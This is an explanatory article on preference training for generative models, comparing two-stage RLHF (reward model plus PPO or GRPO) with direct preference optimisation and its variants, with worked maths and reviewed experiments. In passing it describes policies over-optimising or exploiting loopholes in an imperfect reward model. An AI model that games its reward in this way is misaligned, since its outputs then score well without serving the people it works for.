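# Preference training with and without a reward model: bias, cost and generalisation in generative models

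## How models are trained on preferences, with and without a reward model

Generative models such as chatbots and image generators first learn from huge collections of existing text or pictures. This teaches them which outputs are likely, not which outputs people want. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A language model should learn about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Developers therefore add a later phase of training that uses human judgements of outputs. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one, so they are usually asked to judge which of two outputs is better.

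Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. Developers first use the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which gives any output a score, and then train the generator to produce outputs that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on the comparisons. Some people call both methods RLHF, but it is less confusing to keep the name for the two-stage method, as *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) does.

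DPO appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to build open copies of RLHF pipelines, as Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF. By the autumn, researchers had found data and settings that made DPO work, and models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 followed. A long debate also followed about whether DPO is better than training a reward model. DPO's advocates say that it avoids the reward model's biases, poor generalisation and cost. Others think that the reward model is worth using despite these drawbacks, or that the choice of training data matters more than the choice of method. The two methods share one mathematical objective, and following a single comparison through both is the easiest way to see how they differ.

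### From one comparison to a score

For a prompt that asks for a summary of a Reddit post, a person might read two candidate summaries and pick one. The prompt, the two summaries and the label recording that choice make up a preference pair. Here $x$ denotes the prompt, $y_w$ the winning output and $y_l$ the losing one.

The model that writes the summaries is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible output $y$. A language model computes this probability by multiplying the probabilities of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the prompt and the tokens before it. Preference training normally starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep a frozen copy of this starting model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,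 to measure how far the policy has moved from it.

A label says which summary won and nothing about by how much. To get from labels to scores, RLHF and DPO both assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every output has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that people prefer one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

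If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. Elo ratings in chess are based on the same idea. Adding the same amount to every reward changes none of these chances, so the rewards have no natural zero, a property that DPO later uses.

Real preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry assumption. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the exact condition for it to hold: the log-odds of the preferences must sum to zero around every triangle of outputs. If people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry requires them to pick A over C 88% of the time. If they pick A over C only 73% of the time, their ordering is still consistent, but no set of scores fits those percentages.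 Cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, violate the condition more obviously. They occur when different attributes decide different comparisons, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026).

The reward model turns the assumption into a working scorer. Developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer on top that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights $\phi$ to minimise

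$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the loss of an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. For each pair, the loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below. Once fitted, the reward model can also score outputs that nobody has compared, which RLHF requires.

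### What RLHF maximises

In its second stage RLHF looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own outputs. The other term is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's outputs. The divergence is zero when the policy matches the reference model, and it grows as the policy puts probability on outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for diverging from the reference model.

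Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, applies the penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, where past some point a better score no longer means a better output. The right strength for the penalty depends on the reward model. The PPO runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used $\beta=0.05$, and a lower 0.0325 with larger reward models, which are harder to over-optimise.

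Text consists of discrete tokens, so the score has no direct gradient with respect to the policy's weights. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates outputs for a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished output. Another network, the value network, predicts the score from each point in the text. A token's "advantage" is the difference between how well the output scores and that prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithm in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) also clips the ratio of new to old probability to a narrow range around 1, which removes the incentive for larger changes in one update. The policy then generates new outputs and the cycle repeats.

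*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO keeps the clipping but drops the value network, which is typically as large as the policy. The policy generates a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one output in four scores 1 and the rest score 0, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. The scores can come from a reward model, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes, or from a checkable reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a checkable reward, with a verifier that gives 1 to an answer equivalent to the correct one and 0 to anything else.

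### How DPO gets rid of the scorer

Suppose for a moment that the true reward $r$ is known. The RLHF objective then has an exact solution, and the formula for it is older than DPO. Divide an output's probability under a policy $\pi$ by its probability under the reference model, take the logarithm, and call the result the log-ratio $\ell_\pi(x,y)$. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio, so both terms of the objective fit under one average over the policy's outputs:

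$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(x,y)\big].$$

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Rearranging the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

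A case with three possible outputs shows the formula at work. Let $\beta=1$.

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | log(optimal ÷ reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.731 | 0.380 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.161 | −0.620 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.108 | −0.620 |

The fourth column sums to 1.859, which is $Z$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. B and C keep their ratio of three to two because they have the same reward. The KL penalty keeps A's probability below 1. A policy that always produced A would have a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of 0.693, for a net of 0.307, compared with 0.5 for the unchanged reference model and 0.620 for the optimal policy. Halving $\beta$ would raise A's probability to 0.88, and doubling $\beta$ would lower it to 0.62.

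The next step is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

In the example $\log Z$ is 0.620, so A's reward is 0.380 + 0.620 = 1 and B's is −0.620 + 0.620 = 0. This calculation is infeasible for a real language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every text the model could write. But $\log Z$ cancels in the difference between two rewards, so the last column of the table is enough to give 0.380 − (−0.620) = 1.

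Differences are all that Bradley–Terry uses. Substitute the expression for $r$ into it, and the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for both outputs, cancels:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y_1)-\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\big).$$

The chance of a preference now depends on two sets of probabilities and on no separate reward. What remains is to put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\pi^*$ stands and to fit it to the labelled pairs, exactly as one would fit a reward model:

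$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with $r_\phi$ replaced by the policy's implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Computing the loss requires no sampling during training, and Lambert implements its core in four lines of code.

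Rafailov and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can represent the same preferences as any ordinary reward, even though it has to come from a probability distribution. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every family of such functions contains one member of the implicit form. In the example, the implicit form of (1, 0, 0) is (0.380, −0.620, −0.620), which is lower by 0.620 throughout. The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution, which isn't true of a finite network trained on finite data.

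### What the DPO loss does to the policy

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so the bracket on the right raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The factor in front weights each pair's update. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

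In the example with three outputs, A beats B in 73% of comparisons if people choose as Bradley–Terry predicts. At the optimal policy, each of those comparisons moves the policy towards A with weight 0.27, and each of the 27% that B won moves it towards B with weight 0.73, so the updates cancel and the policy stops changing. If annotators always chose A, nothing would offset the updates towards A, and the gap between the implicit rewards would keep growing whatever the value of $\beta$.

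DPO has no separate KL penalty term and instead includes the penalty implicitly, through the reference probabilities and $\beta$. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the constraint holds at the optimal solution but does not restrain the policy before training reaches it.

The loss also does not determine the winner's probability, because it depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards. Suppose training on "A beats B" moves the probabilities of outputs A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The loss on that pair falls from 0.693 to 0.348, even though A has become less likely and half of the probability is now on C, which is not in the pair. Lambert shows a similar pattern in a DPO run on a small Olmo language model, where the gap widened while the chosen output's log-probability drifted down.

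### Four relatives of DPO

Researchers have proposed many variations on the DPO loss. Four of them recur throughout the literature.

- For identity preference optimisation (IPO), Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, use a squared loss that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, so that unanimous labels cannot drive it to infinity.
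- For Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, need only single outputs marked desirable or undesirable, and compare each one's implicit reward with a baseline that reflects how far the policy has drifted from the reference model.
- For odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, add to the ordinary imitation loss a term that favours the winner's odds over the loser's, which removes both the reference model and the separate fine-tuning stage.
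- For simple preference optimisation (SimPO), Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, take $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token as the reward, with no reference model, and ask the winner to lead by a set margin.

Removing the reference model also removes the KL penalty, even in its implicit form. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, varied data and the base model's resistance to forgetting, and report that their policies stayed close to the starting model.

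### Offline and online training

The original form of DPO is offline. Developers sample pairs of outputs from the reference model once, collect labels, and train on that fixed set. Often they instead reuse a public dataset whose outputs came from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred outputs, so that it resembles the model that produced them.

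PPO and GRPO are normally online, meaning they train on outputs sampled from the current policy. No annotator has seen these outputs, so a reward model has to score them.

Whether to use a reward model is a separate choice from where the outputs come from, however. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs freshly sampled from the current policy, with labels from people, a reward model or an AI judge. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead ran PPO on a fixed dataset, replacing the learned reward with +1 for every preferred output and −1 for every rejected one. This matched DPO on every model they tested except the largest, a Llama model with 30 billion parameters.

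Some setups fall between offline and online training. In one, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five answers to each prompt, built preference pairs from them, and then trained offline. The pairs resembled what the policy would write early in training, but they stayed fixed as the policy changed. A comparison of "DPO" and "PPO" therefore usually changes two things at once, and a better result for either method does not show which change mattered.

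### Three meanings of "no reward model"

People who say that DPO works without a reward model may mean that training uses no separate scorer, that no scorer labelled the pairs, or that the mathematics contains no reward. Only the first is true of DPO by definition.

During training, DPO runs only the policy and the reference model. PPO also runs a reward model and a value network, so it uses four models to DPO's two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO also train without a separate reward model.

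The loss function does not show whether a scorer labelled the pairs, because that depends on the dataset. In the original DPO paper, people labelled the comparisons for the summarisation and dialogue experiments, while a sentiment classifier labelled those for the film-review experiment so that the researchers could measure against a known true reward. Meng and colleagues used a scorer called PairRM to choose the best and worst of their five answers, and found that a stronger reward model in that role gave significantly better results. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a recipe that discards existing pairs in which the rejected answer's reward score equals or exceeds the chosen answer's.

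Such arrangements are now the norm, according to Lambert, who reports that most modern DPO uses preferences from a strong model and that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, from December 2025, used a DPO stage on data scored by a generative reward model. These pipelines still use a reward model, or something like one, to label the data before DPO training, and its mistakes can enter the labels.

According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF makes two approximations. It assumes that a score for each output can replace comparisons between outputs, and that a model of those scores will generalise to new outputs from the policy. DPO does not fit a separate reward model, but it still relies on scores, which is the point of the DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

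IPO goes further and drops the Bradley–Terry model. Its objective is the probability that the policy's output beats one drawn from a fixed comparison distribution, minus a KL penalty. IPO doesn't assume that preferences come from a hidden reward, so they can be cyclic. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin. Each then wins half the time against an opponent drawn evenly from the three, so IPO's ideal policy is the reference model.

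IPO still optimises a score. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it as the RLHF objective with an output's expected win rate as the reward, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note the same equivalence themselves. The optimal policy is still the reference probability times an exponential, with the win rate in place of $r$. Because a win rate must lie between 0 and 1, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward has no upper limit, IPO's KL penalty stays effective when every annotator agrees.

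## The case for dropping the reward model

The case against reward models is slightly older than DPO. An, Lee and colleagues made it in January 2023, mostly for simulated robots, in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. The DPO paper, by Rafailov and colleagues, followed in May. An and colleagues thought that reward models learned from preferences were often wrong, whereas Rafailov and colleagues objected mainly that RLHF was complicated, unstable and took a lot of computation. Surveys such as the one by Xiao and colleagues now list these complaints together, but some could be true and others false.

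### Errors in the reward model

In An and colleagues' experiments, a person compares two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. The reward model must then score every moment of a clip. Developers usually assume that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards of its moments, but people may well look at one part and ignore the rest. An and colleagues plotted predicted rewards against true rewards for a simulated hopping robot and found that the reward model had missed the underlying structure. They also had little data, with 100 to 500 labelled comparisons per task.

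They instead trained a network to predict which of two clips a person would choose, used it to label a much larger collection of clips, and trained the policy to behave more like the preferred clips. This removes the score but keeps a learned preference predictor, so it departs less from reward modelling than DPO does.

Developers of language models have an easier task in one respect, because their reward models usually score a whole output at once, but the developers still have to infer the scores from a limited number of labels. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces DPO by remarking that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can greatly affect the policy. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward models used for image generators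 as imperfect proxies for human judgement.

A small error in the reward model can greatly distort the policy. The best policy for a given reward model multiplies each output's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05, as in the PPO runs of *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, and the reward model overrates one output by 0.1. That output's weight is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what it should be. The same error is hard to notice when the reward model is fitted, because it only turns a 50% chance of being preferred into 52.5%. DPO is just as sensitive, since with the same $\beta$, an implicit reward that is 0.1 too high also means a probability about 7.4 times too high, relative to outputs with the right reward.

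### Outputs that the reward model never saw

During RLHF the policy keeps changing, so the reward model has to score outputs that differ more and more from those in the preference pairs. Training also favours outputs that score well, including those the reward model overrates. In *Beyond Reward*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) argued for training robot policies directly on preferences, partly because a policy optimised on its own may exploit loopholes in a badly calibrated reward function.

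*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) found PPO so sensitive to the reward model when training a 1.5-billion-parameter dialogue model that it tried three versions, trained for one, two and three passes through the data. When the reward model overfitted or became too confident, the KL penalty stopped working and the policy often collapsed into repeating high-scoring tokens. An overconfident reward model exaggerates the differences in score between outputs, and doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty.

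DPO doesn't use a separate model to score unfamiliar outputs, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call a clear advantage. But they also think that an imperfect reward model can help. If people prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, and three of them label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose that answer. Unanimous labels push the gap in reward towards infinity, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice, reward models learn a much smaller gap, partly because developers regularise them. This keeps the policy closer to the reference model, a protection that DPO lacks.

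DPO does not avoid unfamiliar outputs altogether either. Training on a pair also changes the probabilities of outputs outside it, and nobody has checked whether those changes are good. Xiao and colleagues list poor generalisation among the problems of explicit reward models, but when they compare the two methods, they rate RLHF's generalisation to unfamiliar data as strong and DPO's as weak.

### Cost and instability

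Rafailov and colleagues objected on practical grounds that RLHF requires developers to train several language models and to keep sampling from the policy during training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* notes that the sampling alone is usually slow.

Rafailov and colleagues also offered an explanation for PPO's instability. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt score 9 and 10. An algorithm that simply reinforced high scores would make the first answer more likely whenever the policy produced it, even though it is the worse of the two. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline to compare scores with. In their analysis, the natural baseline is the incomputable $\beta\log Z(x)$. Leaving it out does not change the best policy but can make the updates very noisy. PPO's value network can estimate it, though that network can also be hard to train, and some developers have instead used the score of a single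 human-written answer. DPO needs no baseline because the term cancels.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* also reports problems with the value network. In low-precision arithmetic the network failed to fit accurately and PPO could collapse, so the PPO models had to be trained in full 32-bit precision.

These are mostly complaints about PPO, and a developer can drop PPO without dropping the reward model. *D2PO* (2024) tested a method that kept a fixed reward model but updated the policy with the DPO loss. This method generally did better than PPO with a fixed reward model. Ordinary DPO, with no reward model, beat PPO in two of the four settings. The researchers found the DPO loss generally more stable and used it for the rest of their work, in which they kept updating a reward model during training.

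*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) brought the argument to image generation with diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Yang and colleagues were mainly concerned about the effort of building a reward model for each new task. To make a generator draw fewer deformed people, for example, developers would first have to collect a large set of deformed and normal images made from the same prompts, then design, train and tune a network to tell them apart. Yang and colleagues also thought that no automatic method could reliably judge some qualities, such as whether a hand looks normal. Their method, D3PO, therefore updates the generator directly from people's choices between images.

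### The information argument

The most general argument for dropping the reward model is that developers train it on the preference pairs, so it adds no information about people's preferences beyond what the pairs already contain. This argument would apply even if the reward model took little compute and PPO worked perfectly.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, state this using the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let $T$ be people's true preferences, $D$ the labelled pairs and $R$ the reward model fitted to them. Once $D$ is known, $R$ gives no further evidence about $T$, and so

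$$I(T;R)\le I(T;D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Sampling more outputs from the policy doesn't help, because their scores come from $R$. A million freshly scored outputs contain no new human judgements.

Reducing pairwise comparisons to reward scores discards information about how much evidence supports the scores. If output A beats output B in three of four comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. The difference is the same if A wins 75 of 100 comparisons, although that estimate rests on 25 times as much evidence.

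The argument assumes that the reward model learns only from the pairs that DPO would use, and that both methods start from the same pretrained model. In practice, developers often train the reward model on extra comparisons or build it from a more capable language model, either of which can add new information. Swamy and colleagues observe that the best reward models have usually learned from a wider range of data than the datasets used for direct training.

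Even when the assumption holds, the inequality does not show that DPO produces a better policy. DPO also computes its policy from the pairs and can lose information too. The inequality sets an upper limit on what each method can learn, but either may learn less. Some of the lost information may also be noise that would make the policy worse.

The argument also doesn't account for how hard the learning is. Swamy and colleagues compare the problem to a Sudoku with just enough numbers to determine the solution. Filling in more squares adds no information, but it makes the puzzle easier to solve. A reward model might similarly make the information in the pairs easier to use. Two-stage online methods had usually beaten offline direct ones in the comparisons Swamy and colleagues reviewed, and did so again in their own experiments. They therefore treat the information argument as something to explain,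 not as a reason to abandon reward models.

Kang and colleagues suggest that a single-number reward carries too little information for complex tasks, so their method represents the preferred behaviour with a vector. Their argument gives little support to DPO, because its implicit reward is also one number per output.

### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and simpler methods on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters.

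The first task was to continue a film review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. Starting from GPT-2-large, a small language model, the researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and used the classifier to label all six possible pairs. They then trained 22 policies with different methods and settings, and recorded each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence.

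PPO's reward model in this task was also small. The researchers trained it from GPT-2-large for three passes through the pairs and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. But a weak reward model cannot fully explain PPO's result, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's true scores. DPO's advantage here must have come at least partly from better optimisation. An and colleagues found something similar on their more complex robot tasks, where their direct method beat methods that learned from the true reward.

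The second task was summarising Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with ones written by people, and chose DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate fell much more sharply than DPO's.

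People who compared DPO's and PPO's summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's choices depended on the wording of the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when asked for a summary that was concise as well as accurate, but 47% when asked only which one better captured the important points. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A four-point lead over PPO is smaller than the seven-point difference between the two prompts.

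The third task was to answer a single question or request, using Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers improved on the preferred answers in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4. But the experiment had no working PPO baseline, because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the untuned base model. As a rough substitute, they used a learned reward model to pick the best of 128 generated answers to each prompt, and DPO did about as well or better.

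The claim that direct training generalises at least as well as RLHF comes from a follow-up test. Rafailov and colleagues tested policies trained on Reddit posts by having them summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over the reference summaries 36% of the time at temperature 0, compared with 26% for PPO. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. Unlike DPO, PPO had also used extra Reddit prompts without preference labels in training.

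Rafailov and colleagues called this "initial evidence" that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO, and asked for more comprehensive study. The test was narrow because it changed the source of the text but not the task. PPO was already slightly behind on Reddit posts, and the test compared finished policies without measuring how accurately the reward model judged news summaries, so it cannot show that poor generalisation by the reward model explains why PPO did worse.

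### What the argument predicts

Each premise leads to a prediction that experiments can test. The information argument does so only under the added assumption that both methods fully use the information available to them.

| Premise | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The reward model is an imperfect proxy fitted to limited data. | RLHF does worst relative to DPO when there are few pairs, and catches up as the reward model improves. |
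| The policy inherits the reward model's errors and biases. | A bias in the reward model reappears in the RLHF policy, and is weaker in a DPO policy trained on the same pairs. |
| The reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike its training data. | The reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference model, and RLHF policies deteriorate sooner than DPO policies at the same KL divergence. |
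| The extra stage adds cost and instability. | DPO reaches the same quality with less computation and varies less between runs. If the reward model causes the instability, replacing PPO alone will not cure it. |
| The extra stage adds no information. | RLHF never beats DPO when both use the same pairs, prompts and starting model. |

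## The case for keeping the reward model

RLHF has beaten DPO in several careful comparisons, contrary to the information argument. People who favour keeping the reward model cite what developers can do with a separate scorer, and the possibility that judging an output is easier to learn than writing one.

### What developers can do with a separate scorer

DPO learns only from prompts with labelled pairs, whereas a reward model can score answers to any prompt, so developers can keep training the policy on unlabelled prompts. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter policy, on questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 46% to 62%, although the researchers had no preference labels for the training questions.

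New prompts helped only with a strong reward model. A reward model with 13 billion parameters, trained on the general preference dataset UltraFeedback, gave worse results with prompts from elsewhere. Mixing maths and coding prompts into the general ones also did not help overall. The policy's average score on 11 benchmarks fell slightly with every reward model the researchers tried.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds that an explicit reward model can learn general preferences and so reduce the effect of wrong labels. But DPO fits its implicit reward to the same pairs with the same loss, so it isn't obvious why an explicit model would learn the general pattern more easily.

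Developers can also test a reward model before they train a policy on it. They can check how often it picks the better answer from pairs where the better one is already known, as the benchmark RewardBench does, or have it pick the best of several answers. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, picking the best of 16 answers raised Tülu 2's average score by 5.8 points with the 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 with a 70-billion-parameter one, without changing the policy. If a reward model becomes unreliable as the policy changes, developers can retrain it, as in *D2PO*. They can then use it to label the policy's latest outputs more cheaply than people could.

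A higher benchmark score for the reward model does not guarantee a better policy. Adding more preference datasets raised the 13-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it averaged 61.6, compared with 62.2 for the policy trained with the original reward model.

Finally, RLHF trains the policy on its own outputs. With offline DPO, much of the training may be on answers that the policy would rarely produce, and the policy gets no feedback on new mistakes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that PPO and GRPO optimise the reward itself, though from noisy estimates, whereas a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

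### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues begin with a theorem that seems to favour DPO. Suppose the reward model and the policy are equally expressive, meaning that the reward functions the reward model can represent are exactly the implicit rewards of the possible policies. RLHF and DPO then fit the same set of functions to the same preference pairs with the same loss, so they find the same best reward function. RLHF next searches for the best policy for that reward, which is the policy whose implicit reward it is. DPO has already found that policy, so RLHF needs an extra step to reach the same result.

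The theorem holds for any number of pairs, even if they cover few of the possible outputs. It assumes that optimisation is perfect and, when there is a reference model, that the network can represent the ideal policies exactly. The assumption that the reward model and the policy are equally expressive is fairly natural, because developers usually build both from the same network. If RLHF still does better, the cause must be something other than expressiveness.

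Swamy and colleagues suggest that the explanation is how hard each function is to learn. In their maze example, judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction.

A language model writes one token at a time, so it faces the harder of these problems. Take $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives every output the same probability. After the text $s$, the best policy chooses the next token $a$ with a probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, where

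$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }s,a}\exp r(x,y).$$

The sum covers every way of finishing the output. Suppose an answer can open with "Cats" or "Dogs", and each opening has two possible endings. The two answers about cats have rewards of 2 and 0, and both answers about dogs have a reward of 1. The sums of the exponentiated rewards are $e^2+1\approx8.39$ for cats and $2e\approx5.44$ for dogs, so the best policy opens with "Cats" 61% of the time. The policy has to account for all four endings before it writes the first word, whereas a reward model only has to score one complete answer at a time.

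DPO's implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities for individual tokens, so fitting it means learning $Q$ from the preference pairs. RLHF learns the reward from the pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to find the policy. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, even when they are large enough to represent both. If the reward is simpler than the policy, the reward model should need fewer pairs than DPO.

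Swamy and colleagues describe RLHF as searching only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches every policy the network can represent. They prove that if the reinforcement learning stage is exact, RLHF gives the same result as fitting the preference pairs directly within this smaller set of policies. They know of no other practical way to restrict the search like this.

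This explanation is compatible with the information argument, because computation can supply what DPO would have to infer from more labels.

### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested the idea on Reddit summaries, using Pythia language models. They trained the reward model on the same 92,900 pairs as DPO, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and they applied the DPO loss to the best and worst. They call this online DPO, although they sampled only once per run, from the starting policy. Because they used the DPO loss for every policy, differences between PPO and DPO could not affect the result.

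GPT-4o compared the summaries with ones written by people. These are the percentages of comparisons that each policy won, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Reward-model labels, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
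| Reward-model labels, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With the smaller model, a second pass of offline DPO added 2.5 points, while the same amount of extra training on reward-model labels added 9.6 without any new human judgements. Poor tuning of DPO is unlikely to explain the gap, because Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning it and got much better scores than earlier work had.

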